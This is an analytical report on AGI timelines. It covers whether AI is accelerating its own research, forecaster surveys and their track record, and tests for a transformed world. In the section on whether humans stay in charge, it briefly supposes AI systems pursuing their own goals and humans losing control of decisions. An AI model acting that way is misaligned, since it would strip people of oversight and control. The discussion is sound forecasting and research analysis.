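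The estimate of 0.6 is very rough, because Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research and based the 9% on engineers' reports of their own productivity. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms had been improving tenfold a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. Tenfold progress seems unlikely, because it should have raised the index by about 24 points a year, and the index was rising by around 15. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

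The loop could also start strongly and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on harder parts of the work, like designing new kinds of model. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other jobs.

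Compute for experiments may be the tightest limit. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. This is one reason Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months without much more compute. Nobody has measured how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Two economists tried to infer it from what AI companies spend on each, but their results were inconclusive.

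Ramez Naam argues that AI can do less in practice than its test scores suggest, which is another reason for doubt. If he is right, each new model also helps to build the next one less than the scores suggest.

### What Anthropic's data show

The best evidence on the loop comes from inside Anthropic, and it has improved during 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The staff survey was small and coarse, and earlier work by METR had shown that people answer such questions poorly. The report also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

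METR then investigated the question itself. Anthropic let it interview staff and gave it figures on training and compute, and the results of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found in November that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

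Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. Both numbers are very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

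In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives this figure little weight. But it could be consistent with a twofold overall speed-up, because if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long.

The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models the public can't use. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress in the public models alone could reflect a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation for that jump is an unusually large pretraining run. The newer internal models make a one-off jump harder to believe, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish,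 an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster.

If the speed-up is real, and capabilities are advancing 1.9 times as fast while compute still grows fourfold a year, algorithms must be improving about 28-fold a year instead of threefold. If that continued after compute growth fell to 50% a year, effective compute would grow 42-fold a year, compared with twelvefold today. Even with METR's lowest figure for the speed-up, 1.3, it would grow more than ninefold. AI would therefore make up for most or all of the slowdown in compute growth.

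This holds only if algorithms can keep improving at that rate while the compute for experiments grows slowly. Anthropic's data don't show whether they can, because the company's compute was still growing fast when METR measured the speed-up. A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a loop below the threshold would speed progress up for a while too, as companies put AI to work. The pace would have to keep rising without growth in staff or compute to show that the loop is self-sustaining.

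### What would a pause do?

In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Zvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that such collective action would lengthen timelines by an amount that depends on what stops.

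If every company stopped training its most advanced models for a year but chip production and research continued, the companies would end the year able to train a model with twelve times more effective compute than before the pause, and would soon return to the old trend. If research stopped too, they would miss a year of algorithmic progress, a factor of three, which would set them back a little over five months. They would lose the full year only if their computing power also stopped growing.

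In practice, a ban on large training runs would also slow research, since some improvements only show up in very large models. It might frighten investors too, which could make the delay outlast the ban. A lasting limit on compute growth would slow progress more than a short ban. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues predict, a leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take ten years instead of five.

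If AI strongly speeds up its own development, the timing of a pause matters more. If AI is already doubling the pace, a six-month pause now would hold back as much progress as a year-long pause would have in 2024. For this to work, companies would have to stop both releasing their best models and using them for research, because Anthropic has never released the models that have sped up its work the most.

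## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how good have their forecasts been?

Forecasters' dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because they disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. The table gives the main forecasts from the past two years. Each date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, except in the Cybernews row, which shows the period the median respondent chose.

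| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 2028 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which needs no robotics | 2028 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews), October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 |
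| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | The first general AI system, including robotics | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if AGI comes before 2100 |
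| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

Easier targets mostly have earlier dates, but different definitions don't explain the whole spread. HLMI covers physical work and every task, so it is in most ways harder to reach than AGI as LEAP defines it. Yet the AI Impacts respondents expected HLMI eight years earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though they answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. LEAP's date would be later still if it didn't assume that AGI comes this century. Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

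### Eight years of one survey

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost identical questions four times since 2016, so its survey is the best record of how their expectations have changed. It published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, more than 18 months after the researchers answered. Portfolio.hu reports the forecast dates from that round, and Grace and colleagues report the earlier forecast dates for full automation.

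| Year of answers | Researchers | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a year later than Portfolio.hu.)

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18, mostly after 2022. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. Over that year, the expected date for HLMI moved 12 or 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. Dates for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average.

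These changes are roughly proportional. The wait for HLMI fell from about 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from 142 to 93, so both shrank by a little over a third. Respondents may have decided that progress was about one and a half times as fast as they had thought. That adjustment would move a date three years away by one year, and a date a century away by more than thirty. Long-range dates will therefore keep shifting a lot whenever researchers change their minds about the pace.

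Some forecasts have moved later. Respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for three. They also gave later dates for automating surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers. The survey's design may explain some of this, because AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, including any that AI could arguably do already.

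### Why is there a 56-year gap?

The causes Grace and colleagues suggested, such as question order, may explain part of the gap. Differences between respondents can't explain it, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation has narrowed since 2022, but only because respondents now expect both sooner. When surveyed in 2022, they put full automation 3.7 times as far away as HLMI, and that ratio rose to 3.9 in 2023 and 4.1 in 2024. It would be falling if respondents were gradually noticing that the two events are nearly the same.

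Other answers in the 2023 survey also conflict with its 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, yet full automation requires only that machines be better and cheaper. Zvi asks in *AI Impacts Survey* whether respondents really expect people to have AI that outdoes them at everything and leave it mostly unused for generations. He suspects they chose not to think about it very hard.

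In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Yet respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which could do every task, twelve years earlier, in 2042. These forecasts are inconsistent, because solving such a problem is one of the tasks HLMI would have to be able to do.

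People can list the obstacles to a particular difficult task or job, so they forecast a later date for it than for "every task", which brings no particular obstacle to mind. This would explain both gaps, though nobody has tested it on the survey's respondents. Thinking of concrete cases might correct a careless answer about HLMI, or it might make people too pessimistic, so we don't know which answer to trust. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, so the concrete forecast for mathematics seems to have been much too late, although mathematicians may take several years to validate the solution.

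The AI researchers surveyed gave both 2042 and 2098 as answers, and neither is better evidence of what they really think, so anyone who quotes 2042 as the date they expect should also quote 2098.

### How much depends on the question?

Even for a single event, the wording of the question can change the forecast by many years. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

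The 17-year difference is larger than the change in the published date between 2016 and 2023, but it matters less for the trend because AI Impacts has used both versions of the question in every round. Even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate. So the survey is better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than it is for any particular year.

LEAP asked its panelists to consider three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each one. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the panel's surveys, presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, although the question was about the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

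Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An average answer of 23% for "rapid" could mean that every panelist is sure opinion will split and 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so everyone is certain it will lose the vote. The same average could mean that every panelist sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to.

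The institute accepted the point and changed its report, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but less useful, since most readers wanted to know how likely rapid progress is. Panelists will also choose only the closest scenario, so a world quite unlike all three would still count towards one of them.

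LEAP's AGI question largely avoids the problem. It also relies on the panel's future opinion, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that *most* panelists will agree that AGI exists. That is an ordinary probability, although it is about a vote on AGI rather than AGI itself.

### Who answers, and what do they stand to gain?

For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and only about 10% replied. Those who didn't reply may think differently from those who did, and critics have worried most about this for the questions on human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made that criticism of the 2023 round and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

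Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a response rate of about 10% is normal for such a long mailing list. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and respondents are paid, which should attract people with no strong views. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had given the subject little thought gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome as everyone else.

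That reply is fairly convincing about risk, but it doesn't directly address dates. Another of Grace's checks found that researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the six venues, probably also makes the survey's date too late.

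People inside those companies do expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers thought the same about theirs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, also found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies.

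Employees of AI companies may expect AGI sooner partly because they gain if investors believe it is close. They also see newer models and use them more heavily. Among the Anthropic staff, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. And people who think AGI is near are more likely to take a job at Anthropic. The survey can't separate these explanations, but past forecasts give some idea of whose forecasts have been more accurate.

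### Scoring the forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts, starting with his own, against the following 18 months of progress. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his answers with those of other members. The table combines his results with LEAP's published forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
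|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
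| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most panelists, and he was still more than three years too slow. The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that experts had predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed. (Todd gives an even higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. The test's problems change over time, so he may be using a different set.)

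In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and he suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Superforecasters had done poorly at predicting AI progress before. In 2022, the institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted progress in AI, among other subjects. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to predict that things will stay roughly as they are. That habit probably made their AI forecasts less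 accurate.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step when the score had doubled.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium problem by December 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, in addition to the claimed solution to a Millennium problem. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict this, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

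*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, has also held up well. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue has grown even faster than the scenario projected. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion projected for the largest AI company.

The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI surpassing people at essentially everything by the end of 2027, 32 months later. If events continue at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, that would take 36 to 46 months and happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. However, events haven't yet tested the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research during 2027. Running somewhat behind the scenario also doesn't mean that its creators were too optimistic, because it follows what they considered the single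 most likely course of events, and their median dates were later.

### Forecasts that were too fast

A different scorecard gives almost the opposite impression. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one came true, that AI would win a mathematics olympiad gold medal by 2025. The other four were all too fast:

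- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The website deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five settled forecasts are too few to show how often the people who make them are wrong. But three of the four misses are about AI taking over people's work, while the forecasts that proved too slow are mostly about tests and revenue. Forecasters may be underestimating how quickly AI learns difficult tasks, and company leaders may be overestimating how quickly it replaces the people who do them.

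Todd's results fit this explanation. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But he thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, so the forecasters who expected slow progress may not be the only ones who misjudged revenue.

Hinton's forecast is already five years overdue, which is longer than Todd's allowance of six to 18 months. If leaders' longer forecasts were off by the same factor of one to three, AGI predicted in three years would arrive in three to nine years. There isn't enough evidence to know whether that factor applies to forecasts that far ahead.

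### From 18 months to 20 years

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts it could use to judge how far to trust its methods. Grace sees little reason to consider the survey dates highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

The recent misses are also not fully independent. AI's performance in mathematics and programming, its time horizons and its revenue all grew partly because the same companies trained better models, so a forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI in 2025 and 2026 would have missed on all of them. Someone who always predicts fast progress will also look skilled whenever progress is fast. The 18 months therefore provide little more than one observation about each forecaster.

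A surprise of this size also can't by itself move a forecast from 2050 to 2030. In 18 months, time horizons would double about 2.6 times if they doubled every seven months, and 4.5 times if they doubled every four. A forecaster who had expected the slower pace would now find AI about two doublings ahead of schedule, or just over a year of progress at the slower pace. The date moves much further only if the forecaster also decides that the faster pace will last.

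LEAP's experts can accept all the new test scores and still expect AGI around 2050 if they think problems with messy work, reliability or learning on the job will delay it for decades. Fast progress on FrontierMath is little evidence against that view. But some of their other forecasts depend on how fast test scores improve, and those will resolve much sooner.

The panel answered its latest questions in April and May 2026. At the start of that period, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. That would be 2.4 doublings in almost five years, or about one every two years, which is far slower than any rate METR has measured since 2019. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, while the public expected 2037.

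AI's 80% horizon had reached roughly three hours by April, so eight hours is only 1.4 doublings away. That would take about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about ten if it doubles every seven. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the experts will have been wrong about reliability as well as difficulty, and their later date for AGI will be harder to defend. If the horizon instead stays near three hours while models keep solving harder problems, as OpenAI's figures from real research suggest it might, the experts' caution will look much more justified than it does now.

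## What would count as a world changed beyond recognition?

"Changed beyond recognition" has no standard definition, so two people could expect the same future and still disagree about whether the phrase fits it. The closest technical term is "transformative". *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that people use it for anything from the reorganisation of a few industries to a transition as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some proposed definitions set numerical thresholds, such as AI doing most of the world's full-time jobs or earning over half of all wages. Microsoft has used $100 billion in profit as one threshold, but Alphabet made that much in 2024, mostly from advertising.

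Applying a test to past changes helps show whether it is useful. Few people would deny that daily life in America changed enormously between 1870 and 1940, so a test that classes those years as ordinary probably leaves something out.

### How fast would output have to grow?

The easiest tests to check use economic growth. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that a survey after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament counted AI as transformative if inflation-adjusted world output in some year was more than 15% above the highest output in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes rebounds from a slump. Others set the threshold at 30% growth a year.

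These rates are easier to picture as years of ordinary growth. A century at 2% a year multiplies output by about 7.2, and fitting the same increase into a decade takes growth of about 22% a year:

$$1.02^{100} \approx 7.2, \qquad 7.2^{1/10} \approx 1.22$$

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Increase in a decade | Years of 2% growth packed into one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2-fold | 1 |
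| 15% | 5 years | 4-fold | 7 |
| 22% | 3.5 years | 7-fold | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold | 13 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,000-fold | 35 |

A single year of 15% economic growth would be extraordinary, but it would equal only about seven years of ordinary growth, roughly the difference between 2012 and 2019. Growth would have to stay that fast for years before the world became hard to recognise.

Forecasters in the survey considered 15% growth less likely than AGI. The survey asked them to think of AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or that changed the world as much as such AI would. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and 15% growth a 3.8% chance. The median AI specialist gave AGI 20% and 15% growth 15%. These answers deserve limited weight, because the median specialist also gave 15% growth a 5% chance by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than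 the chance by 2070.

Growth figures can also leave out what matters most to people. The economist William Nordhaus, in The New York Review of Books, gives the example of lighting. Lighting a room for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with old-fashioned bulbs and $35 with an LED, so each dollar buys ten times as much light. But statisticians add the new bulb to their price indexes as if a dollar still bought the same amount of light, so none of the gain appears as growth. Health is a bigger omission. Measured living standards rise by 10% if people consume 10% more, but they don't rise at all if people live 20 years longer and consume the same amount each year. AI that cured most diseases could therefore transform people's lives and still fail the test. A nuclear war that halved the world's output could also fail it, even though it left the world unrecognisable.

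### American homes since 1870

In *The end of economic growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) writes that American life "changed beyond recognition" in the century after the Civil War, and some of his best evidence comes from homes. In 1870, working-class families carried water indoors in pails, heated it over a fire and bathed in a tub in the kitchen. In 1880, no American home had electric wiring. By 1940, nearly all urban homes had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet, 58% had central heating and 56% had a refrigerator. The rural South changed much less.

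Life outside the home changed too. In 1870, more than half of men worked in farming, and heads of households usually worked until they became disabled or died. By 1970, people had two-day weekends and retirement, nearly three-quarters of them lived in towns, and life expectancy at birth had risen from 45 to 72.

Homes have changed much less since then. Gordon says the microwave is the only new kitchen appliance since 1970 that has made a significant difference. Econlib quotes the economist Larry Summers, who thinks his grandmother would have been "at sea" if she had returned to her girlhood home, but that he would miss little if he returned to his own childhood home.

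Homes suit Gordon's argument because piped water and wiring can only arrive once. If he had compared how people find information or talk to relatives abroad, the years since 1970 would look far more eventful. He accepts that electronics and communications changed quickly, but points out that spending on them was only about 7% of the American economy in 2014. If nothing else changed, a sector of that size would have to more than triple in a year to raise total output by 15%.

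Growth rates hardly distinguish these periods. Output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, when American cities got electric light and running water, and by almost the same amount, 1.7% a year, after 1970, when kitchens changed little. From 1920 to 1970 it grew by 2.8% a year. Part of the reason is that electrified factories took a long time to become more productive. New products can also spread very fast without raising total output much. Registered motor vehicles rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 26.8 million in 1930, or 31% a year, while productivity grew by around 2% a year.

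### What would match the Industrial Revolution?

Many definitions of transformative AI compare it to the Industrial Revolution, but living standards rose slowly during that period. Figures that Nordhaus takes from the economic historian Bradford DeLong imply that they doubled between about 1800 and 1870, or grew 1% a year. That was fast only compared with earlier growth, since the previous doubling had taken from the first stone tools until 1800. Gordon cites an estimate of 0.06% annual growth in the western world from AD 1 to 1820.

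Matching the Industrial Revolution could therefore mean two very different things. If it means doubling living standards, 35 years of ordinary 2% growth would be enough. If it means the same change of pace, growth has to rise about 17-fold, as it did from 0.06% to 1%. The same jump from today's 2% would take growth to about 33% a year, which is one way to justify a threshold of 30%. (The historical figures cover different places, so this is only a rough guide.)

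Which industrial revolution one has in mind also matters. According to a review from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the second, from 1870 to 1940, had larger and longer-lasting effects on productivity than the first, which brought steam engines and textile mills.

### How many years of progress in one?

People also measure rapid change in years of ordinary progress, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do when they write of a century in a decade. We can now check some forecasts of this kind by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to a 2015 essay by the blogger Tim Urban, which Gizmodo reprinted, Kurzweil believed that the years from 2000 to 2014 had brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and that the next seven would bring as much again. If a century of progress means a 7.2-fold increase in output, the economy would have had to grow by 15% a year until 2014 and then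 33% a year until 2021, but it grew by a few per cent a year.

Kurzweil's claim is easier to defend for computing. He compares his phone with the computer he used at MIT 40 years earlier, which was a thousandth as powerful and cost a million times as much. Computing power per dollar had therefore risen a billionfold, or 68% a year. Kitchens hardly changed for most of that time, even though this rate is more than twice the 30% threshold.

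Anyone who uses this test has to decide which technologies count, how much weight to give each, and which century to use. Nordhaus estimates that total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.7% a year in the United States from 1890 to 1970 and by 1.0% afterwards. Productivity would have to grow by 18% a year to fit a hundred years of growth at the earlier rate into a decade, or by 10% a year at the later rate.

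### A visitor from the past

Urban's essay proposes a test that needs no statistics. He imagines bringing someone from 1750 to 2015, where the shock of seeing cars, recorded music and a phone kills them. If this person instead brought someone from 1500 to 1750, the maps and empires would surprise the visitor but not kill them. To get the same reaction, they would have to fetch someone from about 12,000 BC, before farming. That person would have to go back more than 100,000 years for the same effect. Urban calls each interval a "Die Progress Unit". Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a later talk in which the visitor was George Washington, describes the idea as tongue-in-cheek, but not entirely.

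The intervals shrink from over 100,000 years to about 14,000 and then to 265. Urban suggests that if Kurzweil is right, the next might last only a couple of decades, and people could be as amazed by 2030 as his visitor from 1750 was by 2015. Three intervals that one person chose by imagination can't support much extrapolation. A visitor from 2015 would probably be astonished by a conversation with AI at the end of 2026, but they could still cook dinner, catch a train and do many of the same jobs.

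A version of the test that doesn't depend on anyone dying could also be useful, such as whether a healthy adult from the earlier date could learn within a month to live alone, find work and follow the news. Summers's comparison of two homes is a small version of this test in reverse. Many New Yorkers went through something similar in 2012, when, as Gordon describes, Hurricane Sandy left them without lifts, subways, heating, refrigerators and running water.

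| Period | Yearly growth in output or living standards | Did living standards or output per hour at least double? | Would a visitor from the start be unable to cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 BC to 1750 | Close to zero | No | Yes |
| 1500 to 1750, western world | About 0.06% | No | No |
| 1800 to 1870 | About 1% | Yes | Perhaps |
| 1870 to 1970, United States | 2.3% | Yes | Probably |
| 1970 to 2014, United States | 1.7% | Yes | No |

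None of these periods comes near 15% growth. The last two columns differ for the rise of farming, which supported cities and empires without making most people much richer, and for the years since 1970, when output per hour doubled but homes stayed much the same.

The visitor test depends only on how much the world differs between two dates, not on how long people had to adjust. The economist John Kay imagines someone born when Benjamin Disraeli was prime minister who lived to see Edward Heath hold the office. She would have seen cars and aircraft replace horses, and doctors find cures for most infectious diseases. People like her lived through most of Gordon's century and coped, because the changes came over a lifetime. If the same changes came within ten years, everyone would be in roughly the visitor's position.

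### Would humans still be in charge?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, uses a much stricter test. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether humans as we know them will still be the main force in world events. They would not be if civilisation ended, if software copies of people came to vastly outnumber them, or if AI systems spread across the galaxy in pursuit of their own goals. If someone develops AI this century that can automate science and technology, he gives at least even odds that humans will lose that role before the century ends. He gives at least a 25% chance that events this century will also fix the values of a galaxy-wide civilisation for billions of years.

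Nothing in recorded history counts as a change beyond recognition. Karnofsky's closest comparison is whichever century humans began to emerge in, which may have been the most important century for chimpanzees.

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's “Most Important Century”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Karnofsky's claims are too vague and seem to shift. That is a fair criticism of this test, because being outnumbered differs from losing control. If billions of AI workers took orders from human owners, people would still make the decisions despite being a small minority of the workforce. If companies and governments followed AI advice that nobody could check, people could decide very little even while they held every office.

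The test also excludes upheavals caused by other people. The Spanish conquest of the Inca empire changed the world beyond recognition for those who lived there, but humans were in charge throughout.

### Can today's growth last?

In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky argues that we may be living in the most important century in human history. He reasons that advanced technology will eventually make the future radically unfamiliar, that AI able to automate research could bring that future much sooner, and that such AI will probably arrive this century. He also challenges the assumption that steady growth is the safe forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, the world economy grew by under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history, and has grown by over 2% a year only since about 1800.

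Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates what would happen if growth of 2% a year continued for another 8,200 years:

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}$$

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and he assumes nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse, or speed up until it reaches its limits. If output doubled every year, it would reach this limit within about 250 years.

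Energy use would reach a limit sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that if energy use grew about 2% a year, within 2,500 years people would use as much power as all the stars in the galaxy produce. If that growth took place on Earth, the heat would make water boil at the surface in a little over 400 years.

One objection is that people could keep creating more value from the same matter and energy. Karnofsky replies with a deliberately absurd example in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach even that value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, but correcting this shortens the time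 by only about 120 years.) He admits this doesn't prove endless growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a pattern only a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

We can infer almost nothing about this century from a limit on growth that is thousands of years away. Growth could continue at 2% until 2100, or for dozens of centuries after that, without reaching it. Karnofsky concludes from the limit only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. His argument that the world will change radically by 2100 depends on his separate claims about AI.

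Under Laplace's rule, which Davidson adapted for AGI, someone who knew only that this kind of fast growth had lasted about 225 years would give it a 75% chance of lasting through 2100. The rule doesn't predict whether growth would speed up, fade or collapse in the other 25% of cases.

### Changes in technology, daily life, institutions and values

A world can change completely in some ways and stay familiar in others. The Centre for Future Generations defines "transformative" as "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and these three don't have to change together. A French farmer in 1799 probably used much the same tools as in 1789, but the king was dead and the nobility had lost its legal privileges.

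American homes changed so little between 1970 and 1995 that a visitor from 1970 would have recognised nearly everything in a 1995 kitchen. The visitor might have been more surprised by how many women had paid jobs. So many had moved from housework into paid work that average hours worked per person rose. Gordon argues that household appliances and piped water helped make this possible by cutting the time housework took. Many of those appliances were decades old by then, so institutions and values can change long after the technology that allows them to. Someone who judged the effects of AGI after ten years might miss many of them.

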